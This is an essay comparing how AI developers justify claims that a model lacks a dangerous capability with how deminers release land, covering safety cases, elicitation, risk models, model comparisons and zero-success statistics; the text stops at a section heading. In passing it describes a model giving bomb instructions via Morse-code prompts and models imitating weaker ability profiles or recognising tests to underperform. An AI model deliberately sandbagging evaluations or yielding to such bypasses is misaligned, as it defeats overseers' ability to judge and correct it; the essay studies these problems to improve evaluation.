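# How to justify a claim that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

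## Claims of absence in AI safety and in mine clearance

Before an AI company releases a new model, it usually tests whether the model could help somebody do serious harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or breaking into a company's network. If the tests find no such ability, the company may justify the release partly by claiming that the model lacks it. Humanitarian deminers make a similar claim. They search a field for mines and shells left behind by war, remove any they find, and tell a farmer that the field is safe to plough. In both cases, people rely on the search and can get hurt if it missed something.

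One success proves that a model has a capability, as one mine proves that a field is mined, but no number of failures proves the opposite, because the next prompt might succeed or the next metre might contain a mine. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, says it is widely accepted that tests establish only a lower bound on capability, and quotes Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote in 2024 of "an inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities". The usual explanation is that a claim that a model cannot do something is only as good as the effort spent trying to get the model to do it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Its example is a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, which was discovered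 only after release. Strictly speaking, the testers had missed a route to the ability rather than the ability itself, but a claim that the system could not help a bomb-maker would still have been wrong.

### Safety cases and the inability argument

A developer who wants to offer more than "we tested it and found nothing" can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, where the scope states the conditions under which the argument holds. The burden of proof is on the developer, so a reviewer should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces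 them otherwise. The argument has to be about outcomes, so a list of good practices followed does not count. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort arguments that an AI system is safe into four types. An inability argument is that the system could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A control argument is that the system might be able to cause the outcome if left alone, but monitoring and restrictions will stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the outcome but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument is that once some AI advisers are at least as credible as human experts, people could rely on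 their judgement that other AI systems are safe.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these types in roughly that order as models grow more powerful. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) still lists a hierarchy of inability, control and alignment among the points of consensus in the literature. Inability comes first because, if a model lacks the dangerous capability, it matters little whether a user talks it out of its refusals or a thief copies its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Inability is also the first of these arguments to fail as models improve.

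In the version that Clymer and colleagues set out, the argument needs six things to be true:

1. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, has identified the strategies by which users or the model itself could cause the outcome if nothing restricted the model.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, safe stand-ins for the harmful acts, such that a model which cannot do the tasks cannot carry out the strategies.
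3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at those tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has at them.
5. The model will go on failing throughout the deployment window, the period for which the developer wants to run it, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and AI systems it imitates.

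A test directly shows only that the model failed the proxy tasks. The other claims are about the quality of the test, the skill of the testers and the future. Clymer and colleagues single out the claim about the red team's skill as hard to justify because of scaffolding, the software that people wrap around a model to let it plan, use tools or check its own work. A red team will probably not find the best scaffolding for a task. It can argue that better scaffolding will not help much, or promise to watch for advances and reassess, but neither is a test result.

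### Thresholds and elicitation

Claiming that a model is "not capable enough" also requires defining how much capability would be enough. Many AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that name dangerous capabilities and set capability thresholds. These thresholds are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which the company says it will add safeguards or otherwise act differently. The simplest inability argument is that a model crosses none of them. Buhl and colleagues point out that this is only half of a safety case, since the developer must also justify the thresholds and explain why a model below them is safe enough.

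In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Clymer and colleagues, also as an illustration, mention a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe over the deployment window. These figures differ by several orders of magnitude, and there is no obvious way to convert a score on a set of test tasks into either.

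A model may be able to do more than it does in a test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). A test records performance, so testers use elicitation to draw out the best a model can do, through better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. If elicitation was weak, a null result may be little evidence that the model lacks the capability.

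Tools also make it less clear what the claim is about. Mahran notes that an evaluator can draw the boundary around the bare model, so that prompts and search results are inputs, or around the whole deployed system, so that adding a tool creates a new system. Either choice is sensible, but testing one does not justify a claim about the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the practical point that a deployment that evaluators assessed under restricted access may carry different risks once it has stronger tools or different users.

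### How deminers release land

Deminers have had to be explicit about claims of absence for longer than AI researchers have. The UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS) issued the first international standards for mine clearance in March 1997. The relevant standard is UNMAS's *IMAS 07.11 Land Release* (2009), and the definitions below come from its 2019 amendment. Land release is the whole process by which a country surveys land suspected of containing mines, clears it where necessary and returns it to use.

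Mine clearance starts with evidence of danger. Land becomes a suspected hazardous area if the evidence is indirect, such as good farmland that nobody farms, a former soldier's recollection, or a minefield record that may be unreliable. Direct evidence, such as visible mine parts or an accident at a known spot, makes it a confirmed hazardous area. Even if people have avoided a field for years out of fear, UNMAS asks for evidence to support that fear before anyone puts the field on the map.

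The next step is non-technical survey, in which surveyors collect records, interview residents and look at the land from outside without searching the ground. If they conclude that there is no evidence of contamination, they can release the land, which is then called cancelled land. If doubt remains, teams carry out a technical survey, searching part of the ground with detectors, machines or trained animals to confirm the contamination or find its edges. They do not need to locate every item. Land they release after this partial search is called reduced land. The remaining land goes to clearance, in which deminers search all of a defined area and remove or destroy the specified hazards. Only this land is called cleared land. This order is usual but not compulsory, and a team with good evidence may go straight to clearance.

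At handover, the land passes to its users or to the national authority, along with records of what the teams did and found, and where. UNMAS wants local people involved well before this because people won't use land they don't believe is safe. Monitoring continues after handover in case more explosives are found.

Land can be officially declared safe to use whether deminers have searched it metre by metre or not at all, but UNMAS requires the same level of confidence for cancelled, reduced and cleared land. Where nobody found anything, the test is whether the effort could reasonably have been expected to find evidence of contamination had there been any. An interview with a farmer who has ploughed the field every year since the war might meet this test, but a quick sweep with a detector that cannot sense plastic mines would not. An evaluator with a null result on an AI model could similarly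 ask whether the evaluation could reasonably have been expected to find evidence of the dangerous capability if the model had it.

The January 2026 revision of the standard, the first major one since 2008, goes further in this direction. UNMAS's *29th International Meeting of Mine Action National Directors and United Nations Advisers* (2026) reports that the new text uses the terms "intrusive" and "non-intrusive" interventions and allows remote sensing to serve as technical survey once it has been properly tested. Angela De Santis of the Fondation Suisse de Déminage, who sat on the working group, said the most important change is that authorities now release land when the evidence meets national criteria, whichever activity produced it.

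### What "cleared" means, and the equivalent for a model

"Cleared", the strongest of the three labels, means only that deminers have removed all specified hazards from a specified area to a specified depth. *Technical Note 07.11/03 All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021) adds that national standards should set a minimum clearance depth and a minimum target size. If the depth is 20 centimetres, a mine found at 10 centimetres shows that the claim was false, but an aircraft bomb two metres down does not. National claims can also be limited. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the demining charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG), reports that Croatia has declared itself free of landmines, but the wording is free of all "known" contamination.

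A stated search depth may be deeper than the available tools can reach. Rabie and Basto (2026), in *Land Release Research Agenda*, report that metal detectors, still the main tool, typically detect small objects down to about 30 centimetres and do poorly on mines with little metal. They also report that in some countries the detectors cannot reach the depth that the national standard prescribes. The documented depth there is greater than the depth actually searched.

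By contrast, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes, as an example, the claim that a system cannot do serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". This claim has no limits comparable to the depth and boundary in a mine clearance claim. To support it, a developer would need evidence about every modification and use, including those nobody has invented yet, and it is hard to see what that evidence could be.

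A claim about an AI model can take the same form as the deminers' claim, and the parts carry over fairly well. The specified hazard becomes a named capability. Minimum target size becomes the level of that capability which matters, so that trivial help does not count. Depth corresponds to elicitation, or how thoroughly the testers tried to draw the capability out. The defined area becomes a class of user with a given kind of access. The AI claim must also lapse after a set date or a change in the system, a limit that matters much less for a field. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a hypothetical developer leaves a margin for a year's expected progress in prompting and scaffolding, and for further training up to a stated share of the original compute. The developer must write a new safety case once that margin is used up.

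Take "the model cannot help with cyberattacks", and suppose that the developer of a small model wants to say it. As it stands the sentence is almost certainly false, since any model that writes decent English can help with a phishing email. So the developer first names the capability: taking control of a company's internal network. Then the level: doing so from start to finish, on practice networks that stand in for real ones. For elicitation, the testers give the model a command line and the usual hacking tools, train away its refusals, train it further on solved exercises, and allow fifty attempts per network. The user is someone who can program but has never worked in security. With these (invented) numbers the claim becomes:

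> With this model's help, a programmer without security training cannot take control of a company network like our ten practice networks. This holds even if the programmer has standard hacking tools, fifty attempts at each network, and a version of the model that has had its refusals removed and been trained further on solved exercises. The claim expires after twelve months, or earlier if the weights change or new software raises the model's score on the same exercises.

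This claim is much less comforting than the original. It leaves out phishing and professional criminals, who may need help with only one step. But a reader can see what it leaves out, and a critic knows what would refute it. It is still an inference, though. The testers saw that nobody took control of any of the ten practice networks. Concluding "cannot" from that requires assuming that the practice networks resemble real ones and that other programmers would have done no better.

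### Where mines and capabilities differ

Mines mostly stay where soldiers put them, though Rabie and Basto mention that flooding and shifting sand can leave items deeper than expected. Norwegian People's Aid's *Releasing Valuable Land* also warns that floods and landslides can expose or move explosive ordnance. Better tools do not create new mines in a cleared field, but new scaffolding or a little extra training can enable a model to do tasks it could not do before, even when the starting weights are the ones the testers examined. The expiry date on a claim of absence therefore matters much more for AI models than for minefields.

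Mines can also be counted. According to MAG, deminers cleared 162.88 square kilometres of mined land in 2025 and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines, or about 700 per square kilometre if they all came from that land. Planners can use figures like these to estimate roughly how many mines a search should find. Capabilities have no natural unit. One evaluator may count "hacking" as a single capability while another divides it into forty, so nobody can say that testers have covered half of what a model might do. Evaluators also can't try every prompt in the way that a deminer can pass a detector over every square metre of a field. A null result on a model is therefore comparable at best to reduced land, which is released after a partial search, and not to cleared land.

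Finally, a model might behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a mine does not react to a search, even if it is hard to detect because it contains very little metal. Mahran cites experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to approximate the ability profile of a weaker model, and proves that an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot detect an exact imitation. The proof covers only perfect copies, and a sharp enough evaluator may catch an imperfect one. But it means that a developer who argues for inability from behavioural tests alone is assuming that the model cooperated with the tests, and the safety case should state that assumption.

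## Survey evidence and the choice of where to look

A search can only find what lies inside the area searched, so somebody has to choose that area first. In demining, a surveyor does this, using direct evidence to locate a hazard and indirect evidence to judge how far it might extend.

Imagine that a mine has killed a cow beside a river. A former soldier remembers laying mines from the river up to the road, and the villagers have left the whole valley floor unploughed since the war. The dead cow marks one point in the minefield. The soldier's account extends it to a strip, though his memory may be off by fifty metres. The unploughed valley could mean a much larger minefield, or only that people are afraid. If one farmer has ploughed up to a ditch every spring without trouble, the surveyor can probably draw the boundary there. The surveyor might then mark the strip as confirmed, keep the ground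 next to it as suspected, and cancel everything beyond the ditch.

Countries differ in how much they require before cancelling land, according to *A Guide to Land Release* (2011) from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD). In some places, a surveyor and a community representative simply sign a form stating that there is no evidence of contamination. Elsewhere, the authority may review how long people have used the land, whether anything turned up in that time, what they plan to do with it next, and whether the owner agrees to the change. The planned use matters because twenty years of grazing without incident is weak evidence that it is safe to dig foundations.

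In practice, surveyors have drawn boundaries much too wide. GICHD cites a 2004 study of 15 demining programmes that had physically cleared 292 square kilometres. Only two per cent of that land was contaminated, so deminers had searched roughly 286 square kilometres of uncontaminated land. The study is old, and the percentage depends on how much ground one counts as contaminated around each mine, but it is hard to think of a way of counting that would make the boundaries look accurate. Robert Keeley, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, suggests a cause in the winter 2026 issue of *Counter-IED Report*. In his experience, surveyors worry so much about declaring mined land safe that they draw boundaries too large to be of much use.

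### The same standard for land nobody searched

The surveyors' fear is reasonable, because drawing a boundary too narrowly leaves mines in ground that people believe is safe, while drawing it too widely wastes money and keeps farmers off good land. Keeley points out that a mine harms only people who go near it, so the risk depends on what people do as well as on what is in the soil. Declaring land safe brings people onto it, so a field that a surveyor has wrongly cancelled may be more dangerous than the same field behind a warning sign.

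Keeley argues, in agreement with the UN standard, that deminers have no right to accept a higher residual risk (the risk that remains after all reasonable effort) on land they release by survey than on land they have fully searched. He would hold all released land to a risk of one in a million a year, a figure he borrows from other industries, and would use the spread of past finds to calculate how far beyond the known mines to keep searching.

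It is hard to disagree from the farmer's point of view, since the farmer doesn't choose the method. A field judged on interviews alone can be as safe as one searched with a detector, if it was less likely to be mined in the first place. Suppose that one field has an even chance of being mined, and that deminers search it with a method that would find the mines 99 times in 100. After a clean search, the chance that the field is mined is about one per cent. If the survey evidence on another field already puts the chance at one per cent, that field is just as safe without a search. These numbers are invented, and in practice the figure for the unsearched field is much harder to establish than the detection rate. Deminers can measure how well a detector works by trying it on test mines, whereas the figure for the unsearched field comes from somebody's judgement of witnesses and old maps.

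### The cyber inability template

An AI evaluator also has to decide which harms are worth testing for. The most detailed public example of how to do this is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). It presents an inability argument for cyberattacks as a tree, dividing each claim into narrower claims until evidence can support them directly. Most of the divisions include a side-claim, which must also be true for the narrower claims to establish the broader one. The paper also lists "defeaters", which are specific ways the argument could fail.

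The top-level claim in Goemans and colleagues' argument is that the system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. They divide this claim into areas such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over the AI. The division works only if the list of areas is complete and risks that are acceptable separately don't add up to an unacceptable one. They leave "unacceptable" as a matter of judgement because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical risk. The rest of their argument covers only cyberattacks.

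Cyberattacks then divide into conventional attacks and novel ones, meaning all the others. A developer can list the conventional attacks and test for them, but it can't test for attacks nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, it instead offers evidence that it will monitor for them after release, revise the safety case if they appear, and take the system offline quickly in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters: harm might occur before monitoring catches the attack, especially if anyone can download the model, and the developer has strong commercial reasons not to shut down its own product.

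The conventional branch divides into risk models, each combining a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", the method is finding and exploiting flaws in software, and the target is critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the AI system cannot raise this person to the next tier up, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Developers must test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that take the least skill, on the reasoning that a system which cannot help with these is unlikely to help with anything harder. The argument therefore depends on the developer having picked the right ones. It is hard to be sure of this because governments keep some methods of attack secret, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers consult national cybersecurity authorities.

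The template then uses capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks. In these, the player must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. The exercises must be good predictors of success against real infrastructure, and the pass marks must be set at the right level. Setting them requires knowing how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search, but volunteers in an experiment may not try as hard as real attackers. A developer under commercial pressure might also choose exercises that its system happens to be bad at.

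The developer then chooses the evaluation set-up. The model can attempt the exercises alone or with hints from an evaluator, or people can attempt them with the model's help. One set-up may not be enough, because an attacker who can program might build the model into an automated agent that does better than the attacker would by chatting with the model.

The lowest-level claims are that the system scored below the pass marks, that the evaluators made no serious mistakes, and that they drew out as much ability as the risk model requires. If the risk model includes the most capable attackers, the evaluators need to improve the prompts, tools and further training until more effort brings little gain. Even then, a state with a private database of software flaws might train the model further than the evaluators could. The system might also underperform on purpose. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues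 thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. That judgement needs updating, because developers now report that some models can often tell a test from real use, even where they find no sign of deliberate underperformance.

### A risk model left out

Suppose a developer does all of this well, except that all its risk models are about software flaws. The system fails the exercises, the evaluators have tried hard, and an outside reviewer agrees with the scores. After release, a fraudster uses the system to write to a power company's help desk in the style of an engineer who has lost a password, and the help desk resets it. The test results were correct, but they covered only attacks that exploit software flaws, and the fraudster didn't need one.

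Goemans and colleagues list targeted phishing among the methods to consider, so a careful developer would not miss it. But a developer could still miss any method that is not on the list. Each clean test rules out one way of causing harm. Test results provide no evidence about the separate claim that no other way matters, even if the developer runs the same tests more carefully or more often.

Keeley names poor mapping as one of three main causes of residual risk in land declared clear, alongside poor clearance and deeply buried items. A team may search every square metre inside its boundary while a row of mines lies ten metres outside. Inspectors who recheck a sample of the cleared land won't find that row either, because their sample comes from inside the same boundary. Similarly, an outside laboratory that reruns a developer's tests won't find a dangerous capability those tests don't cover,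 unless it is also free to question the choice of tests.

Testing the easiest risk models first is meant to limit this problem. This approach seems sound for people, who mostly learn easy things before hard ones. But AI models' abilities are more uneven, and a task that is easy for a human attacker may not be easy for an AI model, or the reverse.

Incentives also differ between the two fields. A surveyor tends to draw a boundary too large, because one that is too small may get somebody killed, and deminers have wasted effort on empty ground as a result. An AI developer is more likely to list too few risk models, since each addition means more work and perhaps a later release date. Goemans and colleagues admit that it often remains unclear whether a developer has found all the relevant risk models, and call dealing with such uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

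### Release by comparison

A developer can avoid much of this work if it has already assessed a stronger model. If the stronger model lacks a dangerous capability, and the new model is weaker in every way relevant to that capability, then the new model lacks it too.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5, its report on the model's tests published on 30 June 2026, relies on this argument in several places. One of Anthropic's thresholds is for models that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The company had already concluded that Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model, did not cross it. Sonnet 5 scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research, so Anthropic wrote that the earlier analysis "bounds the case for Sonnet 5" and did not repeat its internal staff survey.

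This is the closest thing in AI to cancelled land, which surveyors release without searching the ground. But Anthropic did run automated tests on Sonnet 5, and much of the evidence here is about a neighbouring model, whereas surveyors cancel a field on evidence about that field. Technical survey involves a similar step, since teams may release unsearched ground based on what they learned next to it.

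The argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if its premises are. The assessment of the stronger model has to be right, because any mistake in it carries over to every model judged by comparison. The new model also has to be weaker in the specific capabilities that matter, not just on average. Anthropic's published scores allow a partial check of this. The table also includes Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. Anthropic obtained the cyber scores with its safeguards switched off.

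| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 0 | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Trials that produced a working Firefox exploit | 0% | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Multi-stage attacks completed (CyScenarioBench) | 3.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |
| Virology questions that include images (score out of 1) | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

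The comparison looks strong for Sonnet 5 on exploit development. The gap to Mythos 5 is so large that no reasonable change in method would close it.

Biology is less clear. The relevant threshold is whether a model could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judged Sonnet 5 "comparable" to Opus 4.8 and drew the same conclusion about it. Because Sonnet 5 did not advance the frontier, Anthropic ran only automated tests, without expert red-teaming or uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people. Yet Sonnet 5 mostly did better than both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on one test, which asked models to predict whether modified shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. This result does not show that Sonnet 5 is dangerous, and Mythos 5 still did better, but it means Anthropic could not have truthfully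 called Sonnet 5 "no more capable" than Opus 4.8. For known weapons, Anthropic treats the model as possibly able to help and relies on safeguards rather than arguing that the model lacks the capability.

A similar complication arises in OSS-Fuzz, a test in which a model has to find a flaw in open-source software and start to exploit it. Sonnet 5 scored 0.8 out of 1 on two targets, while Opus 4.8's best score was 0.6. Anthropic's two cards also contradict each other about Opus 4.8. According to the Sonnet 5 card, it failed to score on 38.5 per cent of targets, but according to the Opus 5 card, it scored on 38.5 per cent. Sonnet 5 scored on 54.5 per cent, so whether it was behind Opus 4.8 or well ahead depends on which card is right. This probably didn't affect the release, but anyone relying on a comparison needs the older model's scores to be correct.

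Opus 5 is a harder case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 24 July, reports that it performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biology tests and slightly better on some. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this area, and again left out expert red-teaming and uplift trials.

That conclusion rested partly on a small experiment. Anthropic asked each model to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 protein-design campaign by itself and deliver 30 designs for a protein that would bind one target but not a near-identical one. Mythos 5 had one run and delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 had two runs at different effort settings. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one and none in the other, where it got stuck checking its own work.

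Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run these experiments at scale. Three runs are few, and better instructions might fix the failure. A user who told the model to stop checking and deliver the designs might have got them. If so, the experiment measured poor elicitation, which weakens the argument for skipping the more expensive tests. Anthropic also argues in the other direction, with some justification, that narrow automated tests may miss the judgement that long, open-ended research requires, and that Mythos 5 may well have more of it.

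Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute got different results when they compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5 on cyberattacks. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits. The Institute, whose findings Anthropic reprints, tested an earlier version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and found the two models about equally capable. That version took over one network in eight of ten attempts. On a better-defended network, it got a step further than any previous model but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. Anthropic gave Opus 5 nearly the same cyber safeguards as Claude Fable 5, its most capable model on general release, so it was not relying on a claim that Opus 5 lacked dangerous cyber capabilities.

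The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also lets companies justify releasing a model by comparing it with another. Companies that sign the code must normally have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can claim an exemption if it demonstrates that its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, based on comparable benchmark scores and similarities such as architecture. *Overview of the Code of Practice* mentions a related exemption from publishing summaries of safety documents, for models that are "similarly safe or safer". The encyclopedia article adds that the information needed for such a comparison is typically available only for models from the same provider. The exemption therefore removes outside evaluators in the cases where outsiders would find the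 comparison hardest to check.

### A jump off the trend

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good test of this reasoning. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploiting flaws, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

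Anybody who directly compared Mythos Preview with an older model on hard exploit tasks would have seen that it was stronger, and could not have released it as "no more capable". The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports such a step up over earlier frontier models. This jump is a problem for the shortcuts people take when comparing models.

Old tests can hide differences between models, because equal scores on an easy test are poor evidence of equal ability. When people first compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, both models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, so they looked about equal until newer and harder benchmarks separated them.

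Testing an early version can also understate what the final model can do. Some evaluators had a checkpoint of Mythos Preview saved before training was complete, and it was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Test results for Opus 5 could have the same problem, because the UK institute's tests, the protein-design runs and the AI research tests all used earlier versions, although Anthropic judged the one in the AI research tests to be representative of the final model and may be right.

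Extrapolating from earlier models can also mislead. Goemans and colleagues suggest that steady improvement across a family of models is some evidence against sudden jumps. But The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the UK institute put the doubling time of AI cyber capabilities at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster rate. It was unclear at the time whether this was a new trend or a single jump, but in either case a developer who had judged the next model from the previous few would have been too confident.

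Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting software flaws, but the evidence was mixed on whether it was better at finding them. The number of serious flaws published by 21 organisations rose to 262 per cent above its 2025 baseline in May, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. "Cyber capability" is therefore too broad a category for comparing models, because a model can be far ahead at one of these tasks and ordinary at the other.

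A jump in capability also raises the reference point for later releases. By July, Opus 5 could count as not advancing the frontier when compared with Mythos 5, although it had produced 99 working exploits on a test where Opus 4.8 had produced two. That comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that releasing Opus 5 changed little for people who had only had Opus 4.8.

### The objection from safety science

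*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York, argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method used for aircraft and power stations. In those industries, a safety case begins with the design of a system and continues until the system is taken out of service. It explains which hazards the engineers identified and what they did about each one. The case for an aircraft engine's safety rests on decisions made throughout its development, and test results are only one part of it. AI safety cases are mostly written after development, and argue that the developer looked for problems and found none. The York researchers think that no other safety-critical industry would accept this. They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case is used to approve what a company has already decided to do.

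The York researchers criticise the cyber template for supporting its claim about novel attacks with evidence, namely the monitoring and emergency plans, but giving no argument to connect the two. Evidence of good monitoring supports the claim that the developer would notice a novel attack and respond, but the template, as they quote it, claims that the system poses no risk of one.

Goemans and colleagues could reply that they conceded much of this in advance. They call the template a proof of concept, say that it does not guarantee safety, and note that assurance also matters before deployment, for instance when deciding whether to train a model. Buhl and colleagues say they do not claim that their sketch of an inability argument would be sufficient or sound. These caveats address the charge of overclaiming, but not the charge that developers should be doing something else.

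A better reply is that AI developers do not decide what a model will be able to do in the way that engineers decide how much thrust an engine will have. Anthropic says that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and attributes the model's skill at them to general improvement. Even a perfect record of careful design decisions would not have revealed those 99 exploits. The argument for an AI model therefore has to rely more on testing than the argument for an engine does, at least until developers can predict capabilities much better than they can now.

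The kind of evidence the York researchers want can still help. One of their examples is filtering information about weapons out of the training data. A record of what a developer filtered out, and how thoroughly, would help a reviewer much as an army's record of where it laid its mines helps a surveyor. It would give the reviewer a reason besides the test scores to expect that the model lacks a piece of knowledge. Evaluators would still have to test for that knowledge, because filters miss things and a model with a search tool can look up what it never learned.

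## What a search that finds nothing shows statistically

Suppose a developer has chosen sensible tests and the model has failed every one. After three failed attempts, the model might well succeed on the next, but after three thousand, success would be surprising. Basic probability theory quantifies this intuition and shows when further attempts would be wasted effort.

### Zero successes in n trials

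If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds one time in a hundred will fail ten attempts in a row about 90 per cent of the time, so ten failures are hardly evidence against a success rate of 1 per cent. It will fail 299 in a row slightly less than 5 per cent of the time.

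If a model never succeeds in testing, statisticians set an upper bound on its success rate by finding the rate at which that result would have had only a 5 per cent chance. They exclude that rate and everything above it, since higher rates make the result even less likely. After 299 trials with no successes, testers can exclude a rate of 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. "95 per cent confidence" means that people who always follow this rule will wrongly exclude the true rate at most one time in twenty. The probability that this particular model's rate is below 1 per cent need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

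Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true rate of these outcomes could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on one such series.

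Excluding a rate ten times smaller takes ten times as many trials. Testers need 2,995 clean trials to exclude a rate of 0.1 per cent and 29,956 to exclude 0.01 per cent. Running that many may be practical if each trial is one short question with automatic marking, but probably not if each is a day-long attempt to break into a simulated company network.

### The chance that something is still there

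A farmer wants to know how likely it is that his field is mined, given that the deminers found nothing, and a confidence bound doesn't give him that probability. It depends on how likely it was that the field was mined before the search (the prior) and on the chance that the search finds a target that is there (the probability of detection, d).

Take 100 fields, of which 20 are mined, so the prior is 20 per cent. A search with d = 0.9 exposes 18 of the mined fields and misses two. The 80 safe fields also come up clean, which makes 82 clean results, two of them wrong. The chance that a field with a clean result is mined is 2/82, or about 2.4 per cent. With d = 0.5 the search misses ten, and the chance is 10/90, or about 11 per cent. In general:

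> chance after a clean search = prior × (1 − d) / (1 − prior × d)

The prior matters a great deal when a search has found nothing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A dye that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 15 patients out of 10,000. Doctors have given a new dye to 167 patients without any reaction. By the rule of three, its risk could be as high as 1.8 per cent, twelve times that of the old dye. But suppose the doctors initially expected the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, and were 95 per cent sure that it was less than five times as risky. After the same 167 patients, they can be 95 per cent sure that the risk is below 0.11 per cent. Even priors that statisticians consider neutral give upper limits ranging from almost zero to 1.8 per cent.

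Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use everything they know. That seems right for dyes, because analysts may have decades of experience with similar chemicals. It is riskier for a new AI model, because the obvious prior comes from the previous model, and Claude Mythos Preview was well ahead of its predecessors' trend. A developer who had done the doctors' calculation for that release would have started from a bad prior and got a reassuring number.

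They also warn that a cautious estimate can stop being cautious when it is used in another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives a false-alarm rate of at most 3 in 13,000, and using that upper limit puts the chance that she had the disorder at 1.8 per cent. Their best estimate of the false-alarm rate, 1 in 14,000, puts it at 5.3 per cent. A developer who justifies releasing a model by comparing it with an older one could make the same mistake. If the older model failed all 520 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.57 per cent. If the developer uses that figure and then measures 0.3 per cent on the new model, they would report an improvement in safety, even though the older model may not have been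 able to do the task at all.

### When every pass misses the same thing

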